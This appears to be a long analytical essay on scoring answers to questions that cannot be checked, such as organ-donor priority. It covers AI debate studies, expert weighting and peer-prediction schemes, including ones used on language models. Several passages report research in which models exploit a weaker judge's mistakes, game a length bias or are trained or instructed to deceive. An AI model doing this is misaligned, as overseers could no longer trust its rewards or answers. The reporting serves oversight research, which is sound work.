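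Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Here, accuracy with consultancy was 78% for human judges and 54% for AI judges. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

These models are long out of date, and the results probably depended a great deal on hiding the story from the judge. In their review of later experiments, Carro and colleagues report that when nothing was hidden, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Someone unsure whether organ donors should get priority may lack some facts, but there is no hidden text that contains the answer.

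Consultancy is a natural comparison because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, it resembles a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer. But experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, which an honest adviser would not do, so the comparison may make debate look better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) drops this requirement. According to Carro and colleagues, that study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

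### Claims about COVID-19 and the climate

Khan's judges had no reason to care about the stories, but people often have firm views on public questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers. The study recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued both sides with sources to cite, and the judges gave a verdict before and after each session.

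| Share of correct verdicts | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap exists because consultancy made them less accurate. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% of their final verdicts were right. Among sceptical judges, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

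Judges also stated how confident they were. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The judges who had talked to a consultant would have scored 0.25 if they had always answered 50%.

Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about the climate, but only with AI judges, so we don't know whether people with strong views on climate change would respond the same way. All of the claims were factual, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Even if a debate settled this, people could still disagree about whether a government should require masks.

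### 507 judges and ten unfamiliar subjects

Carro and colleagues published the largest recent experiment in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, each argued for one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers relied on the model knowing more than the judges instead of hiding text from them.

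They recruited 507 people online as judges and divided them among five conditions, including debate, consultancy and group discussion. In each condition, about half began with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one. Each person judged only one session, so earlier sessions could not influence their judgment.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

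The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because the debate group happened to start well below 50%. A debate that only confused the judges into guessing would also have raised their score, to about 50%. With roughly a hundred judges per condition, the group's final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The experiment therefore shows that debate improved people's answers, but leaves some doubt about whether they ended up better than chance.

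Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related claims, which matters more for extending such results. Some judges read a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or merely supported research. They then had to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. A judge who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should find the second question easier.

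Accuracy went from 50.6% on the original claims to 58.4% on the related ones. The second score was not significantly better than chance (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%; p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, because this score was close to that of ordinary debate. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better. The result is therefore compatible with full transfer and with none, even though the original and related claims concerned the same subject and both had factual answers.

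Combining judges' answers helped more. When small groups voted and the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate and then answer again did not improve accuracy.

The answer key also has a weakness: the researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. The key probably contains few mistakes, but any mistakes would limit how reliable the experiment can be.

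### Mixed results for AI judges

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates past AI judges. These are the results for models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
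| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these judges could already answer the questions correctly, so debate could do little to improve their answers and could still make them worse. Gemma, a small open model, would have done much better without the debate.

The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a true or false general belief while remaining open to strong arguments. Debate helped some of these models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which improved from 50% to 60%. But Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more likely to stick to the belief it was given. It's hard to tell whether such a model has failed to learn from the debate or is following the instruction to hold its belief.

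A tester therefore shouldn't assume that a debate format that works for people will work for AI judges, or that one AI judge can stand in for another.

### Weighting experts by their results

Known answers can also help decide how much weight to give each expert. Roger Cooke developed his "classical model" for subjects such as volcanic hazards and melting ice sheets, where people have to make decisions before they have good data. Experts first answer "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each quantity, they give one number that they believe the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, another for a 50% chance and a third for a 95% chance. These three numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, and across the seed questions, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall in them.

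Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. If there are N seed questions, s is the share of true values that landed in a bin and p is the share that should have, then

T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p)

T is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large through bad luck. With 20 seed questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1:

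- Expert A's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2. T is 1.8 and her calibration score is 0.62.
- Expert B's counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. T is 12.4 and his calibration score is 0.006.

Expert B was overconfident, since eight true values fell outside his ranges when about two should have. The model also gives each expert an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, and multiplies it by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Even if B's narrower ranges gave him twice A's information score, A's weight would still be about fifty times B's.

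This seems to work, at least on more questions of the same kind. Researchers can rarely observe the answers to the questions they care about, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) extended the analysis in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted panels were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but their ranges were much more informative.

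In an older comparison, performance weights won in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which gives the weights an unfair advantage.

Cooke and colleagues also checked whether the differences between experts were due to chance. They repeatedly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, compared with the two or three studies expected by chance.

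Many studies use only about ten seed questions, so the weights are rough. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Seed questions may also overlap. If several concern oil prices, one unexpected market move will make a good expert miss all of them. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social-science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

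Zheng and Zhang (2026) apply a similar weighting to AI models in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*. On a hard multiple-choice test, a panel of seven models of mixed quality scored 87.8% with weights and 83.8% without. The best single model scored 88.0%, so the weights mainly kept weaker models from lowering the panel's score.

In all this work, the seed questions come from the same field as the questions of interest. If transplant specialists scored well on seed questions about registration rates and waiting times, that would be a reason to trust their predictions about a priority rule. But their score wouldn't justify giving them extra weight on whether past willingness to donate should count, because no seed question tests that.

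### Shulman's proposal for philosophy

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, hopes to get past this limit. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that AI could give expert advice on matters that people now treat as a "realm of subjective judgement". Some people already do better than others at such questions, including political forecasts, which suggests to him that further progress is possible. He also said that people would need ways to test AI advice before trusting it.

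In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes Shulman's plan. Developers would train several superintelligent AI systems to follow different "epistemic constitutions", meaning broad approaches to reasoning. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general principles. Researchers would test which constitution does best on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting. They would then ask the systems that follow it philosophical questions and trust the answers.

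Bentham's Bulldog himself raises the main objection, that good moral reasoning may depend on starting from the right intuitions. Suppose two AI systems reason equally well and agree on every fact about transplants, but one starts by judging that people who offered to donate organs have a stronger claim to receive them, and the other that only medical need matters. They will get the same score on every checkable question, so we can't use the scores to decide which to trust about organ donors. If moral realism is true, one of them may be mistaken, and the test won't detect it. There may be no mistake to detect if moral claims only express attitudes, in which case choosing between the systems means choosing between their attitudes.

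He replies first that human intuitions often go wrong because of biases, such as a failure to grasp large numbers, which a superintelligent system would presumably lack. This helps if one of the two starting judgments came from a bias, but neither obviously does. He also replies that the plan gets us "about as close as we can get". If excellent reasoning on everything we can check isn't enough, he finds it hard to see what could assure us that an AI system has reached the right answers.

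That is a decent argument for preferring the system with the best record. But it is little help in deciding how much to trust that system, and a tester can always leave the question open.

Something better may also be available. In the comments at Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, one reader suggests studying how checkable and uncheckable subjects differ, and adjusting for the differences. We could also ask whether an AI system's rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. Another reply proposes adding philosophical cases where people are already confident of the answer. For example, a system that recommended that hospitals allocate kidneys by eye colour would fail. Such cases would catch gross errors, but both systems in the organ-donor example would pass.

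### The ladder, and errors that pass upwards

*Can AI do philosophy?* also proposes an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, without requiring particular conclusions, and developers use the grades to improve the systems. Once the systems are better than the philosophers, the systems grade the next generation, and so on.

For this to work, graders must be able to recognise philosophy that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they usually can, since it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is doing very good work than to match it. One commenter replies that this is "not at all obvious". We can recognise clarity and ingenuity in work we couldn't have produced, but it is less clear that we can spot a subtle mistake in it.

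A grader who misses a mistake rewards it, and the next generation then learns to make the same mistake and to approve of it in others. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, and no later generation repaired the damage, the standards would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. The plan therefore depends on errors shrinking from one generation to the next, and nobody has shown that they would in philosophy.

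Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can measure what happens when a weaker model judges a stronger one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI model to solve problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model accepted its answer. The trained model soon overtook its judge and then began exploiting the judge's mistakes. Its rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

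Adding a critic to argue against each solution largely prevented this. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. But the critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it learned to write very long arguments and won nearly every time, because the judge was biased towards longer text.

This is encouraging for debate but rather worrying for the ladder. Kenton and colleagues could see accuracy falling because the problems had known answers. In philosophy, they would have seen only the rewards rising, and they could not have distinguished that from progress.

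### Whether truth-seeking carries over

Shulman's plan assumes that ways of reasoning that work in one subject will work in others. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a 2026 study from the Anthropic AI Safety Fellows program, tests this on a small scale. It takes truth-seeking to be an AI model's ability to challenge its own beliefs through reasoning. Since this is hard to measure directly, the study lists seven ways of failing at it:

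| Failure | How the study measures it |
|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail | An AI judge scores the answer |
| Putting acceptability ahead of the evidence | An AI judge scores the answer |
| Repeating common wisdom | An AI judge scores the answer |
| Confirmation bias | Whether the model's starting belief predicts how it will change its mind |
| Sycophancy | Whether its reasoning gets worse when the user backs a false answer that is easy to defend |
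| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict an answer from the first model's other answers |
| Vague claims that nothing could disprove | Whether the answer helps another model predict facts found elsewhere, such as search results |

The last measure failed. Different predicting models gave conflicting results, and the scores did not correlate with ratings from LMArena, a site where users vote for the chatbot answers they prefer. The consistency measure did correlate with those ratings, but the ratings show what users like, so they are also a proxy.

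For the first three failures, the best AI judge used a form of debate, and its scores correlated at 0.595 with human ratings. The study compares this with the correlation between two panels of reviewers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, which it gives as "rho=5.8". This must be a misprint, because a correlation can't exceed 1. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) gives the original figures as 0.575 for the reviewers' initial scores and 0.586 for their final ones.

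The AI judge agreed with people about as well as the two NeurIPS panels agreed with each other, which isn't very well. The panels reached opposite decisions on 23% of papers, and one rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The study also doesn't establish that the AI judge would stay reliable if developers trained models to get favorable judgments from it. The judge in the mathematics experiment became unreliable under that kind of training.

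The seven measures were only weakly related. When the researchers trained models to do well on one measure and tested them on another, performance on the second stayed the same or got worse about half the time. Only two combinations showed clear transfer. Training for consistency reduced conceptual confusion, and training for accurate forecasts improved consistency.

One technique that did better was to reward models for mentioning the considerations people had raised about a question, whatever conclusion the models reached. This brought large improvements on other subjects and measures. It seems to have made the models better at thinking of considerations, without obviously improving their judgment about which ones matter. Asked about organ donors, such a model might list reciprocity, medical need and people who never heard of the register, and still weigh them badly.

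In the experiment closest to Shulman's plan, the researchers wrote several sets of general instructions for the models, similar to simple epistemic constitutions, and measured how accurately the models forecast events and reviewed academic papers under each set. They found zero correlation between accuracy on the two tasks.

This is weak evidence against the plan. Average Brier scores varied only from 0.215 to 0.235 across the instructions, so any correlation would have been hard to detect. Reviewing is also a noisy standard of accuracy, as the NeurIPS figures show. The study compared models from before mid-2024 and was presented as groundwork for later research. Today's models may be better at transferring skills between subjects.

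A tester can check for carry-over in the same way before relying on it. She can find which of two forms of debate does better on some subjects, such as medicine, and then see whether it also wins on others, such as history and economics. If the ranking changes between these subjects, where the answers are known, she has no reason to trust it on organ donors. She has some reason if the ranking stays the same, especially if the questions required judges to weigh considerations against each other as well as find facts.

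## Scoring answers against other people's answers

Testing a method on questions with known answers doesn't score its answer to the organ-donor question itself. Peer prediction does, by scoring each person's answer on how it relates to other people's answers. Its inventors wanted to reward honesty where nobody can check the answers. But honest answers can still be false, and on moral questions it is much harder to establish that answers are true than to reward honesty.

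### Predicting another person's report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) is aimed at restaurant guides, online shops and academic reviewing. Nobody can look up the right rating for a restaurant. Paying diners for agreeing with each other avoids that problem, but it can reward lying. Someone who has a bad meal at a restaurant with a good reputation still expects the next diner to enjoy it, so she would earn more by pretending that she enjoyed hers.

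Miller and colleagues' solution is to treat each report as a forecast of another person's report. A diner says only whether her meal was good or bad. An organiser uses her answer to work out how likely another diner is to report a good meal, then scores that forecast against the other diner's actual report. The organiser can use any strictly proper scoring rule, such as the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of that report.

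Suppose half of all restaurants are excellent and half are mediocre. At an excellent one 85% of diners enjoy their meal, and at a mediocre one 45% do. A diner who enjoyed her meal should think there is a 71% chance that another diner will too. If she didn't enjoy it, she should think the chance is 54%. These are the scores she can expect if the other diner is honest:

| | She reports "good" | She reports "bad" |
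|---|---|---|
| Her meal was good | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Her meal was bad | −0.75 | −0.69 |

Honest reporting has the higher expected score in both rows. After a bad meal, she believes there is a 54% chance that the other diner will be happy. Reporting "bad" gives her that forecast, while reporting "good" gives her a forecast of 71%, which she thinks is too high. The scores are negative because they are logarithms of numbers below one, and the organiser can add a constant to make them positive.

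This depends on a common prior, meaning that the diners and the organiser all start with the same beliefs about how many restaurants are excellent and how often their food pleases people. The diners' private experiences must also be related, so that a good meal and a bad meal lead to different forecasts of what someone else will say. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes a scheme, drafted by AI agents to make teachers grade honestly, that scored each teacher against a number unrelated to what she had privately observed. An AI reviewer rejected the scheme because it could not reward honesty.

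Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a strict Nash equilibrium under these conditions, if people want only to maximize their expected score. This means that if everyone else is honest, anyone who lies has a lower expected score.

It is also an equilibrium for all the diners to say "good" whatever they ate. Each then scores ln(0.71) = −0.34, and one who switched to "bad" would score ln(0.54) = −0.62. Honest diners average about −0.63, so in this example they would all score higher by ignoring their food. Miller and colleagues can remove the extra profit by making each diner pay for someone else's score, so that the total is always zero. But the group then loses nothing by always saying "good", and its members save themselves the trouble of forming an opinion. Miller and colleagues also suggest that the organiser pick the comparison diner at random afterwards, and send an outside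 expert to check suspicious patterns. An expert can check the diners' answers by tasting the food, but it is not clear what she would check if a committee unanimously favoured priority for organ donors.

Another problem arises when people know more about each other than the organiser does. A member of a hospital committee might oppose priority for donors while knowing that the chair supports it. If the organiser uses her answer to forecast the chair's and scores her on that forecast, her honest answer produces a worse forecast than she could have made herself, so she has a reason to give the answer she expects from the chair. Miller and colleagues propose letting people report such knowledge separately.

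### The Bayesian Truth Serum

The organiser of a restaurant guide can estimate the common prior from years of old ratings. For a moral question that nobody has surveyed before, there is nothing to estimate it from. Drazen Prelec, an economist and psychologist at MIT, removed the need for it in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Respondents still need a common prior, but the organiser doesn't have to know it. Instead, each person answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Her score is

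ln(actual share of her answer / average predicted share of her answer) + α × the sum over all answers of [actual share × ln(her predicted share / actual share)]

The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions, and the positive number α sets how much this part counts. The average prediction is a geometric mean, which is close to the ordinary average when predictions are similar.

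Suppose 40% of people say that registered organ donors should get priority, and the average prediction was 25%. Then

- "yes" earns ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47
- "no" earns ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22

Most people said no, but fewer than expected, so "no" loses points. For the prediction, someone who predicted 40% gets zero, the best possible score. With α set to 1, someone who predicted 25% gets −0.05 and someone who predicted 10% gets −0.31.

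People should give whichever answer they expect to be surprisingly common, which is normally their own. Suppose everyone starts out believing there is a 45% chance that 40% of the public favours priority, and a 55% chance that only 10% does. Each person's own opinion is a small piece of evidence about which figure is right. Given that evidence, a supporter thinks the higher figure is 77% likely and predicts 33% support, while an opponent thinks it is 35% likely and predicts 21%. If support really is 40%, these predictions average about 25%, as in the example.

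The supporter can now expect 0.18 points for saying yes and −0.13 for saying no. The opponent can expect 0.02 for saying no and −0.33 for saying yes. Both do better by being honest, because each expects other people to underestimate how common her own view is.

Prelec proved that, in a large enough population with a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher expected score for the answers. This improves on the restaurant scheme, where everyone could score higher by saying "good". But some dishonest equilibria score equally well, such as the one where everybody swaps "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions.

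The proof requires people who hold the same opinion to draw the same conclusion about how common it is. This may not hold for the organ-donor question, because a supporter who works on a transplant ward will probably predict a quite different level of support from one who has never discussed the subject.

### Answers that are more popular than predicted

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) later used the same pair of questions to look for the truth. It proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predict.

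The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city in the state. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and that most people will get it wrong. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, so the predicted share for "yes" is very high. The actual share is lower, so the method selects "no".

Prelec and colleagues explain this with two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know these percentages but don't know which world they live in, so their predictions fall somewhere between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% say yes, which is lower than predicted. The right answer, no, is therefore surprisingly popular even though most people reject it.

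Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two-thirds of people vote yes, the yes-voters are 67% confident and the no-voters are 83% confident. The right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. Only the predictions distinguish the two questions. By their figures, people would predict about 81% "yes" votes on the first and 42% on the second.

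They tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of twentieth-century artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that answers would be split nearly evenly. On the 290 items for which people had also given their confidence, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

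Majority votes on the art prices tended to undervalue expensive works. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, so the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

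### From capitals to moral questions

If 40% of people favour priority for organ donors, but people predicted on average that only 25% would, then "yes" is the surprisingly popular answer, and a tester who trusted the rule would conclude that the minority is right.

On the Philadelphia question, the facts affect what people believe. Some people have learned that Harrisburg is the capital because it *is* the capital, and fewer would say so if it weren't. Without that link, there would be no reason to expect the surprisingly popular answer to be true. The two possible publics in the truth serum example differ only in how many people favour priority, not in whether priority is fair. That difference is enough for the scoring to reward honesty, which only requires a person's opinion to be evidence about other people's opinions. To find out whether priority is fair, a tester also needs opinions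 to be evidence about fairness.

Some moral realists will say that if priority really is fair, careful people may be somewhat more likely to see that it is, much as they are more likely to get a sum right. Respondents would also need some idea of how opinion would divide if priority were unfair. The view of many realists that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise need not rule this out, since the same is true of arithmetic, and people can still guess how many of their friends would get a trick question wrong. So a realist can use the rule without contradiction, but she has no test of it on moral questions like the one on state capitals.

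The rule has less to detect on other views of morality. If moral claims express attitudes, a gap between 40% and 25% shows that people misjudge each other's attitudes. If a society's own standards determine what is right within it, the 40% might matter, but it is hard to see why the 25% would.

The gap also has many ordinary explanations. For example, supporters may keep quiet for fear of sounding harsh towards the sick, or newspapers may mostly quote critics. Either would make "yes" surprisingly popular whether or not priority is fair.

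Prelec and colleagues are more hopeful. They say that their method, unlike a prediction market, can be applied to claims that nobody can verify, such as conjectures about what another policy would have done, and they list artistic merit among its possible uses. However, their art test was about price, which has an answer key. They also say that the best answer given the available evidence may be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading, and suggest adding "given current evidence" to the question.

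That limit is serious for moral questions because everyone may have missed the same thing. Suppose none of the respondents thinks of the people whom registration campaigns never reach. Their answers and predictions will still be consistent with each other, and the respondents will earn the same scores as if no such people existed. All of these schemes compute scores from what people report, so they can't detect a mistake that appears in every report.

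A tester can still learn something useful from the figures. If twice as many people support priority as others estimate, and nobody defends it in a debate, the reason may be embarrassment more than a lack of arguments. The truth serum would help even if it only stopped people from giving the respectable answer instead of their own.

### Trying the serum on philosophical judgments

Experimental philosophers survey people about cases and concepts, and usually pay them the same whatever they answer, so a participant who wants to finish quickly has little reason to think. In *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge*, Philipp Schoenegger (2021) proposed paying participants with the Bayesian Truth Serum, because experimenters can't mark philosophical answers right or wrong. He found that people gave significantly different answers when the serum determined their bonus.

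Schoenegger and Steven Verheyen then tried to replicate this in *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), fixing their methods and analysis in advance. They found no significant difference between people paid using the serum and people paid only for taking part. By the standard they had set beforehand, this was a failure to replicate, though they allowed that a smaller effect might exist or that other questions might give different results. They also found weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes a person's own.

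If that last finding holds up, asking people "what share of people will say yes?" in order to score their opinions about organ donors may change those opinions. Even a clear difference between paid and unpaid answers would not have shown which set was more honest. To judge that, researchers would need to know what people really think, or at least have some behaviour to compare with the answers. For organ donors, they could ask people whether they have registered and check the register.

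### Forecasts that nobody can settle

Forecasters have a similar problem with questions about the distant future and about policies that nobody tried. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed asking two groups of skilled forecasters the same question and scoring each person by how close she comes to the other group's median. If she thinks the other group is competent and trying to get the answer right, her best guess about their answer is also her best guess about the truth.

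Karger and colleagues found that, on questions that had answers, people scored against other people's answers were about as accurate as people scored on the outcome. They then used the method to estimate how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Ordinary scoring rules would not have worked for policies that governments didn't adopt.

The method's weak point is that it gives a forecaster who believes she knows better than the others a reason to hide her view. Suppose a transplant specialist thinks there is a 30% chance that a priority rule would raise the number of donors, but expects the other group to say 60%. If her penalty is the squared difference between her forecast and theirs, she expects a penalty of (0.30 − 0.60)² = 0.09 for answering honestly and none for repeating their view. If she repeats it, the method loses the information that makes her worth asking. Letting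 the groups exchange reasons beforehand might help, if she can persuade the other group.

Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen deal with this in a different way in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023). In their market, people make predictions one after another and see the earlier ones. After each prediction there is a small chance that the market closes. The organiser then pays nearly everyone according to the final prediction. If that is q and someone had predicted p, her score is

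q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is highest when p = q. If the market ends at 0.70, a prediction of 0.70 scores −0.61 and a prediction of 0.30 scores −0.95.

The last forecaster has seen everyone else's predictions and also has her own information, so her answer can stand in for the truth. A forecaster who knows better than the crowd can hope that later forecasters will learn from her prediction and keep it. The random ending matters because a forecaster who knew she was last would have nobody to be scored against. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is very nearly the best strategy if everyone believes the others are honest.

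It is reasonable to think that later forecasters know more about whether a priority rule would increase donation. On whether the rule is fair, they know more about what earlier forecasters said, and they may understand the issue better if those forecasters also gave arguments. But the market pays forecasters for predicting where opinion will end up, so if the crowd settles early on a mistaken view, they can profit by sticking to it. The holders of the UMA cryptocurrency who ruled on whether Zelenskyy had worn a suit had much the same incentive, since they lost tokens for disagreeing with the majority.

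### Peer prediction for language models

AI developers have taken up peer prediction because they increasingly need to judge models that know more than the judge does. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a small model, which they call the expert, to score larger ones. The expert estimates the probability that model B will give the answer it gave, and then does so again after reading model A's answer. Model A's score is

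ln(probability after reading A's answer) − ln(probability before)

If reading A's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, A earns ln(2.5) = 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, A loses 0.69. The expert never has to decide whether either answer is correct.

In their slides, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once round the outside of a circle of radius 3? Most people say three, but the answer is four, because the curved path adds a turn. The question appeared in an American college admissions test in 1982, and its author got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that others will say three, while those who say three don't expect anyone to say four. More generally, better-informed people can often predict the answers of less informed people, but not the other way round.

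People today can predict the thinking of past generations better than those generations could have predicted theirs, and one question in the slides is what this means for moral progress. It probably doesn't mean much by itself, since later people can read what earlier people wrote whether morals have improved or got worse. In the organ-donor dispute, a well-read supporter of priority and a well-read critic can each recite the other's arguments, so judging their views by how well they predict each other would favour neither.

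Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. All the questions had answer keys, which they used only to check the results. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

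Qiu and colleagues also compared how well AI judges and peer prediction distinguish honest models from models instructed to deceive. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, and still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers think this is because a weak expert can't solve the problem alone and has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer worsens its prediction more and gets a lower score. The result also held for a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

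If all the models share a prior, honest answering is provably an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives them a higher score. If their priors differ, honest answering is still approximately an equilibrium, provided that the priors come from the same population and the pool of models and experts is large enough.

This resistance to deception has limits. When at least half of four participants were deceptive, one expert gave the deceivers higher scores. A much smaller expert usually still scored honest participants higher. Qiu and colleagues have no guarantee against models that coordinate their lies. In one-to-one comparisons, the honest version of a model outscored the deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models they paired. A bigger expert could also be worse. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, high scores went slightly more often to wrong answers.

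For moral questions, the most important figures are the correlations between a model's average score and its accuracy in different subjects:

| Subject | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ less in science and mathematics. The models are from 2024, and stronger ones may do better. But a correlation near zero on humanities questions with agreed answers gives little reason to trust the scores on questions without them.

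Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, try a simpler version that works with any chatbot. They ask an AI model whether two texts are about the same source, rather than which text is better. The score is the share of matching pairs the model labels correctly, plus the share of mismatched pairs it labels correctly, minus one. A model that gets 80% of the matching pairs and 70% of the mismatched pairs right gives a score of 0.5, and guessing gives zero.

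They compared faithful summaries, translations and reviews with lazy or manipulated ones. Their method clearly separated the two groups in all ten of their datasets. When they asked the same AI model which text was better without showing it the source, it separated the groups in only four. In one case it ranked summaries containing an invented conspiracy theory above summaries written by people.

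The hardest dataset was peer reviews of scientific papers, which also come closest to contested judgments. Robertson and Koyejo used their score to tell pairs of faithful reviews from pairs in which one review was problematic. It ranked them correctly 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, compared with 70% to 77% for translations and summaries. They say the score measures how much information a text preserves and should not be used as a measure of quality in general. A model could raise it by adding useless details from the source to a summary. Similarly, two essays on organ donors could score well together because they repeat the same bad argument.

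### How many questions such schemes need

The truth serum can score answers to a single question because people also predict how others will answer. Many later schemes ask only for answers and look for patterns across several questions. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) works out how many questions these schemes need if the payments must meet two conditions. People must not be able to raise their expected payment by distorting their answers, whatever the unknown relationship between different people's answers, and the payment must average zero when those answers are unrelated.

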